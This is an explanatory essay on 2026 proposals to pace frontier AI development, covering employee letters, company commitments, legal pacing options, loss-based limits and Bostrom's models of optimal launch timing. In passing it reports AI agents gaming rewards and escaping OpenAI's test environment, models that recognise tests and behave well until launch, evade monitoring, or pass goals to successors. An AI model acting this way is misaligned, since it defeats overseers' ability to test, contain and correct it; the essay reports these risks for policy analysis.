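On 28 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face incident became public, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and they did not specify a speed, date or capability that should trigger a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause.

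Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count by Andrew Trask, who found that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff had signed the statement. Senior people were much more likely to sign than these averages suggest. Amodei and Pachocki both signed, and their companies endorsed the statement. Dean Ball, who had objected to the 2025 call for a ban and had since joined OpenAI, also endorsed it. He did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for doing so.

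Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent, and that a bridge whose engineers disagreed like that would close immediately. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought the vagueness was necessary, because it let people who disagreed about the size of the danger and when to act sign the same statement.

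Because of this vagueness, the signatures also show little agreement about what to do. Amodei says companies must improve their models more slowly. But IFP's definition of pacing would allow capability to grow much faster than it does today, as long as companies move resources away from the most dangerous kinds of automated research once those cross a set threshold.

### If-then commitments

IFP's version is an if-then commitment, a threshold rule that requires specified safeguards before a developer goes beyond a specified dangerous capability. This lets development continue while the danger is remote, and people who disagree about how soon a capability will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. The rule depends on a test that detects the capability in time and on safeguards that someone knows how to build. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer has to pause until they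 are.

Companies' commitments are often vague and come with little justification. Karnofsky (2024) defends this in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He thinks rigorous research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so companies should publish rough commitments early, try them out and improve them, as they do with products. He suggests that critics should worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve open questions.

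Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows the difficulty with this approach. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise because Anthropic feared that stopping while less careful companies went ahead would leave the world less safe. The company would now delay development if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. In June it pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival will always refuse.

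The policy also has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought her colleagues' findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

Karnofsky's argument allows for revisions like these, and Anthropic's reason for the change is serious. But the company removed the part of its commitment that could have been the most burdensome. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has revised a promise because it learned something or because keeping the promise had become a burden.

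### Four ways to set the pace

A law would be harder to revise. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for such a law. The group brainstormed them in the week after the employees' letter and calls them tentative. All four would apply to American companies and rely on auditors with extensive access inside them.

The simplest option is a full pause. Companies would have to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers, leaving none to train new ones. The government could impose this with almost no preparation. Companies might generate training data to use when the pause ended, and human researchers would still find ways to run models more cheaply. The AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume.

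Another option is to require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Some safety research also improves capability, and the project counts this as equivalent to another 5 percent in its forecasts. Regulators would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would then pay for all of the research and share the benefits with its competitors.

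One weakness of the publication rule is that companies might leave their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and the research would then be less applicable to their real systems. The project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the rules worked. Another weakness is that fixed shares gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. The project thinks extra time is worth more later, when the risks are greater and more capable models can help with alignment.

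The government could instead require companies to use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a new model before it could help build its successor, and it would be longer before any model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to the next one. The rule would slow progress most if AI was greatly speeding up its own development, so people who doubt that it is would have less reason to object. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model counted as AI research, and companies could exploit any exemption for safety work.

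Ideally, the project would cap the risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the coming period, and the government would require it to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month. The project derives this figure from an illustration in which racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful development lowers that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for eighteen months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent, close to that 40 percent.

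A monthly cap limits the total risk only if the cap falls as the dangerous period grows longer. Over thirty months, the same three companies could run a combined risk of about 60 percent without breaking the rule. To hold the total at 40 percent, the government would have to lower the cap to just under 0.6 percent a month.

One percent is also very high by the standards of other industries. The project notes that American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash.

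Under a risk cap, companies would benefit from anything that made them safer, not only from going slowly. A company might choose a less efficient model design because the model's reasoning would be easier to monitor, or withdraw a model it caught trying to pass on its own goals. But the risk estimates would depend on judgment. Companies would press assessors for low numbers, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimates. Compute shares are a cruder measure, but auditors can count them.

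The members of the AI Futures Project agree that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether it should begin today, though all would start with a moderate trial.

American rules could provide only limited time. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind without that help. Amodei wants a year or two for alignment. The lead might cover the first year, but a second would probably require China's cooperation.

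Amodei calls for coordination with China but also for tighter controls on chip exports to it. China's state-backed Global Times called his September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Reuters' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, and President Trump also dismissed calls to slow down.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic has also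 paused the general release of new frontier models.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later ones more capable. This is a short version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag. Amodei recommends that the law require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest he recommends. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, which is a reason to start with a short wait but also to doubt that voluntary waits will ever be long.

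Outsiders cannot easily check either measure. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and the company decides when its safety work is good enough. It also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Anthropic's October share filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. That makes the delay more believable, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

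### OpenAI's limit and Kaplan's objections

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They propose limits on how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's. These limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

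In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggests measuring a language model's capability by its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over a text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76. From the first of these models to the last, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

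Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a set loss limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Loss is useful for this because it may register a jump in general ability before anyone has thought of a test for the skills that come with it.

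Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the figures and published Anthropic's own. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally:

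| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on loss alone would have missed nearly all the progress of that period.

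Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores, as OpenAI's agents did in July. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models showed somewhat less misalignment than its smaller ones, so a rule that favoured small models with heavy reinforcement learning might make misalignment worse. That evidence is uncertain, because the larger models may be better at recognising a test. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic also worries that labs held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit rose.

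Pachocki had already conceded several weaknesses, including that the measure omits later training and that labs using different data are hard to compare. Since he wants to use loss alongside other measurements, Kaplan's objections apply mainly to using it alone. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, embedded auditors and a delay before new models help to build their successors. This combination would be harder to game but would leave more to dispute when a company approached the limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

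### Whether the companies can set their own pace

Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is winning the race, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it, and he fears that evaluators who earn far less than the staff around them will end up applying for jobs at the company. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

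*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic from new competitors that could not afford to comply. It adds that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

Amodei replies that he wants a law covering every American frontier company, including the unwilling ones. Under his November proposal, public agencies or licensed outside evaluators could block the training or release of a model. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Such a law would answer much of Karpf's complaint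 about self-regulation, but until it exists, Anthropic chooses its own delays and can limit what its evaluators see. A law confined to frontier companies would spare most start-ups, though it would burden any that caught up.

A stricter law would not settle whether the standard of safety is high enough. Mowshowitz considers even the top of Amodei's race "woefully inadequate" and wants a much better argument that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely. Amodei compares the risk with that of less careful companies leading the field, while his critics compare it with the risk of not building superintelligence yet. In the AI Futures Project's illustration, pacing cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent. That is a large improvement on racing, but still about four times the 10 percent chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable.

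## The case for building soon because delay costs lives

Supporters of a ban and supporters of pacing both value time because it lets safety work catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk an academic subject, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that waiting also leads to deaths. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, from disease, ageing and other causes. An aligned superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing. If so, people it could have saved would die during each year of delay.

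Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody does. Some writers compare building it to Russian roulette, which anyone can survive by declining to play, but Bostrom compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once. Without it, the daily risk is small, but it adds up until the disease kills him. A sensible patient asks how dangerous the operation is, how much longer he would live if it worked, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

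That reply is true of everyone now alive, but humanity would continue through their children. Bostrom deliberately leaves this difference out by adopting a person-affecting view, in which the value of an outcome depends on how it affects people who already exist. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people would also count, so extinction would be a far greater loss than eight billion deaths.

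### Where the 97 percent comes from

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without it people have 40 more years to live on average, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who stayed at that level would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

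(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

So launching increases the average person's remaining years at any risk below about 97 percent. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

This does not show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and Bostrom says it would be misleading to read it that way. The model leaves out the option of launching later, which may be better than both alternatives. It also relies on an average, so at a 90 percent risk life expectancy rises from 40 years to 140 even though there is a nine in ten chance that everybody dies on the day of the launch.

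On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that the paper's arithmetic is the same for a bargain in which 97 percent of people certainly die and the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to this, yet it is better than the paper's bargain for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected numbers match. He also pointed to his later models, which include more of what matters.

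Bostrom thinks the tolerable risk of misalignment could be even higher than 97 percent, since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. His model includes no outcome worse than death, but another commenter argued that such a system might cause one, for example by holding people in permanent servitude.

### How long to wait for safer AI

The patient can also postpone the operation. Bostrom's next model uses hazard rates, where a hazard rate is the chance per year of dying for someone still alive. The rate before launch is *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, and the rate after a successful launch is *m*₁ = 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe is *p*₀ today, and safety work reduces it by a fixed fraction *g* each year, which gives a continuous rate *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). If the launch happens at time *t*, expected remaining life is

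*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch time is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. In words, people should stop waiting when another year of deaths would cost more than another year of safety work would save.

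If the risk is 20 percent today and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait is only eight months, and the risk at launch is still almost 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years. Faster safety progress can shorten the wait because the work is finished sooner. If the 50 percent risk halves each year, the best wait falls to 3.9 years. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, because waiting achieves so little. If the 50 percent risk falls by only 1 percent of its value each year, the best choice is to launch at once.

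Bostrom simplifies by assuming a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which overstates the harm of short delays. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year of waiting, more than three times the 62 million who actually die each year. People alive today have 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths will come late in that period. Using 62 million deaths a year in the formula lengthens the best wait in the 20 percent example from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but on Bostrom's other assumptions the best wait is probably years rather than months.

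### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three refinements, each added to the ones before. The table shows how each changes the result when safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. The second column gives the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching, and the columns after it give the best length of wait for different starting risks.

| Model | Limit for now over never | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
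|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Plus a 3% yearly discount | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | 72% | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Plus risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means valuing a year of life less because it comes later. At 3 percent a year, an expected 40 years are worth about 18 years today, and an expected 1,400 are worth about 33. This lowers the limit from 97 percent to 44 percent. The first calculation gave such a high limit largely because it counted a year in the tenth century of a person's life as much as next year.

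The better life would be after launch, the earlier it makes sense to launch, up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, launching immediately would be best only at risks below about 34 percent, given the same discounting and safety progress. At higher risks, it is better to wait and improve the odds of reaching that life. A large gain in quality can also reverse the effect of discounting, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. When life after launch is twice as good and the risk starts at 50 percent, raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 percent shortens the best wait from 6.7 years to 5.7.

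The last refinement accounts for risk aversion, since few people would stake their remaining life on a coin flip that might double it. Bostrom uses the utility function *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where *x* is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life and γ measures risk aversion. He takes γ = 0.26 from research in health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person with these preferences would refuse the coin flip and would also wait somewhat longer for superintelligence.

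Bostrom concludes that refinements like these do not overturn the basic result that long waits are unusual. That is fair if safety work makes steady progress. But if it cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year from a starting point of 50 percent, discounting raises the best wait from nothing to 29 years, adding a better life after AI brings it back to nothing, and adding risk aversion raises it to 4.4 years. Nobody knows how quickly safety research is reducing the risk, so it is hard to tell which part of the tables applies to the real world.

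Even the launches calculated to be best are very dangerous. If the starting risk is 50 percent and progress is 10 percent a year, the best launch under all three refinements comes when there is still a 21 percent chance that it will kill everyone. That is twice the risk that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

### A short pause once AGI exists

Safety work probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will work on AGI. Once it exists, they can test AGI itself in controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by slower progress as researchers solve the easier problems. Amodei's case for pacing depends on a similar belief.

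In Bostrom's two-phase model, the first phase lasts until AGI is ready to deploy and the second is a deliberate pause before deployment. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year until then. During the pause, the annual reduction is 70 percent for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the following year, 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months if today's risk is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent, and three years if it is 80 percent.

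Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout the results because Bostrom assumes that progress slows at those points, so the figures are less informative than they look. The model supports pausing while safety work is going unusually fast, but it cannot be used to predict how long that pace will last.

When Bostrom lets the decision-maker speed up the first phase as well, the best plan is often to hurry to AGI and then pause before launching it, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is ten years away, today's risk is 50 percent, and safety work in the meantime would cut it by 5 percent a year. The best plan is to get AGI immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years and launch. The risk at launch would be about 26 percent, compared with 16 percent if people waited the ten years and then paused for just as long.

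Hurrying makes sense only if the burst of progress would be as large with ten fewer years of preparation. That is doubtful if researchers need mature methods to use their access to AGI. The plan also requires developers to keep a finished AGI contained while they study it. Agents less capable than the systems Bostrom has in mind escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, five months after his paper appeared.

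The best length for a pause also depends on conditions during it. If near-AGI systems spread bioweapons or provoked wars, waiting would become more dangerous and the best pause would be shorter. A breakthrough against ageing would lengthen it by making waiting safer. In a scenario where AGI is available now with a 50 percent risk, cutting mortality to one death per 1,400 people a year lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to nearly 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent.

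A commenter on LessWrong objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, although his conclusions depend heavily on that likelihood. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would help make longer waits worthwhile, but said it had been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause late rather than early.

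### Letting tests decide the date

In the models so far, the decision-maker knows the risk. In a further model, the decision-maker knows only that the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with risk *r* fails the test with probability *r*, so a very dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. A single test does little to show whether the risk is 10 or 20 percent.

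With testing, the best plan is a policy that responds to evidence rather than a fixed launch date. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing the tests and keep working on it if it fails. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and safety work proceeds at 10 percent a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to three and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 percent to 11.5 percent. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk, because developers no longer hold back systems that look safe.

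Bostrom warns that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. They must also be hard to cheat. In his model, a system with a 99 percent chance of causing catastrophe passes one test in a hundred, but a system that recognised the test and behaved well until launch could pass every time.

### Who gains from an earlier launch

The best launch date differs from person to person. If the starting risk is 50 percent and safety progress is 10 percent a year, then in the model that counts only life-years, someone who expects to live 10 more years should want a launch in about four months, while someone who expects 60 should want to wait almost 13 years. Sick people, like old people, should want an earlier launch. People whose lives are poor or miserable also have reason to accept more risk, since they have less to lose and more to gain.

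People in poor countries are younger on average, but they still have fewer years left to live and so less time to wait for AI. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. The difference in age only partly offsets this gap.

Bostrom also argues from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If the old, the sick and the poor are worse off, their interests deserve extra weight, and those interests favour an earlier launch.

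The old have fewer years left than the young but have already lived more, so whether they are worse off depends on how one counts. Bostrom rejects the view that years already lived should weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim. Counting total lifespan still favours an earlier launch in rich countries, because people now around 80 can expect shorter total lives than the young, who will benefit from decades of medical progress.

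The main rival view is that about seventy years makes a full life and later years add little. This view would favour a considerably later launch, since the young would have the most to lose from a failure. Bostrom thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

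All of this assumes that the benefits reach everyone. One LessWrong commenter asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received the treatment. Average life expectancy worldwide would rise by less than five hours. The average is also a poor guide because it can rise when very few people benefit. At a 10 percent risk of extinction, it rises as long as at least one person in about 300 gets the 1,400 years, even though the other 299 bear the risk and gain nothing. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals might gain more than others, but treats that as outside his subject. The priority argument depends on the old and the poor being among those who gain.

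### From a best date to a policy

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, because nobody can simply choose the date. A badly designed pause could push development towards secretive or less scrupulous groups, or shift AI towards weapons by exempting the military. Chips and methods might keep improving while training was paused, making progress explosive once training resumed. A temporary pause could also become permanent, in which case, he thinks, everyone now alive would die of the usual causes.

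He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But in February 2026 he thought the leaders were only months apart, which leaves little lead to use up. Government moratoriums and international bans could last longer, but with a greater risk of lasting too long. He sees some promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period near the critical point.

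Many readers still took the paper as a call to speed up. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of accelerating AI, praised Bostrom for endorsing acceleration, while the philosopher Émile Torres called the paper abhorrent. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit had predicted on LessWrong that people would use the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan to suggest that faster is better, while leaving out the assumptions behind them, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

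### What existing people want

Kulveit's main objection is that the model is wrong even about the people it includes. Besides long and pleasant lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. A surgeon would ask the patient about such things, but the model's planner picks the date by considering only the length and quality of lives.

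Bostrom replied that the comparison leaves the decision with the patient, and that working out the trade-offs can help whoever decides. Superintelligence might also help people understand the world, much of which already baffles them. As for children, he argues that concern within families roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and her grandchildren may accept an earlier one for hers.

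That answer covers relatives who are already alive, but not a couple who want to have children or people who want humanity to continue. Those are wishes of existing people, so a person-affecting view could count them. Bostrom said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside and might never write.

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same point in *Full speed ahead!* He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He regards giving people long lives at a high risk of killing them all as an unacceptable kind of paternalism, even if a defender could say that they misunderstand their own interests. He also faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. People's reluctance is weaker evidence than Häggström suggests, since they may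 not believe they would live to 1,000. But it does show that the risk aversion Bostrom assumes, which he takes from choices about normal lifespans, may be much too low for this choice.

### Leaving out future generations

The restriction to existing people is more surprising because Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. Häggström calls the sentence that limits the new paper to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the paper's reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. Häggström holds him responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, when the other half may come too late.

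Bostrom told his LessWrong critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as correct overall. He thinks it may deserve some weight within a more complex ethics, or a seat in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories each get a share of the vote. Philosophers often isolate one view to see what follows from it, and he had done the same with the impersonal view in his earlier papers.

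Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, did not object to the method but thought Bostrom had not kept to it. In the paper's conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on one moral view. Habryka also argued that the choice of view settles the answer in advance. If only people now alive matter and only AI can give them very long lives, they should obviously gamble a great deal on AI. Earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's survival for any slim chance of immortality, and we might not exist.

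Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the living than on future generations. Another commenter supported him by citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people given the simplest version of the question did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The evidence on birth rates and spending supports only the claim that people have the first attitude, but Bostrom's model needs them to have the second.

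Even a little concern for future generations lengthens the wait considerably. One reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a 20 percent starting risk and safety progress of 10 percent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their remaining life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from almost 19 percent to about 6 percent.

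## The case against demanding safety assurance first

Bostrom objects to long waits because people die in the meantime. Other critics would object even if waiting shortened no one's life, because they think proof of safety is the wrong thing to demand of a new technology.

Lawyers call this demand the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, which says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts it with a broader version from a 1998 conference of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, without requiring that the threat be serious or the precautions cost-effective.

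The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls the mild version of the precautionary principle quite sensible. The strongest version puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this version "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden. It would also forbid a ban on superintelligence, because nobody can prove that the ban is safe. The ban might start a war over enforcement, or leave people without AI's help in the next pandemic.

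The paralysis goes away if the principle covers only the worst kinds of harm, and Sunstein has proposed two such versions. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. For irreversible harms that regulators know little about, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends paying for an "option" to prevent the harm later.

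Employees of the AI companies asked for something like this option in their July letter. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, calls it "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). But the option helps little if no one uses it in time, and a government that waits for clearer evidence may find that the dangerous system already exists.

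Regulators who cannot put a probability on a disaster may be drawn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein's later paper *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible case, warns against the rule when avoiding the worst outcome would impose high costs, sacrifice large benefits or create uncertain new risks. A long worldwide ban on AI could well do all three. Sunstein's narrower principles therefore support taking precautions against an AI catastrophe, but do not settle whether a ban is the right precaution.

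### Whether the danger is too speculative

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 is an example of this kind of risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements settled which. An estimate of a 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects how events might unfold, and more observation is unlikely to settle it.

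Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can work out odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar past events and no precise model, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

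But a speculative risk can still call for action. If the measurements of YR4 had stayed unclear, it would have made sense to prepare a mission to deflect it. Astronomers could also study the asteroid without bringing it closer, whereas the surest way to find out whether a superintelligence is dangerous is to build one. And if a figure of 10 percent can't be justified, neither can one close to zero. Carlsmith argues that if people admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by restraining AI, and they still oppose restraint, they are in effect saying of those scenarios that "our plan is to die".

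Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary business practice to weed out dangerous systems. They argue that a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They also regard AI deception as an engineering problem that developers can handle with testing and monitoring.

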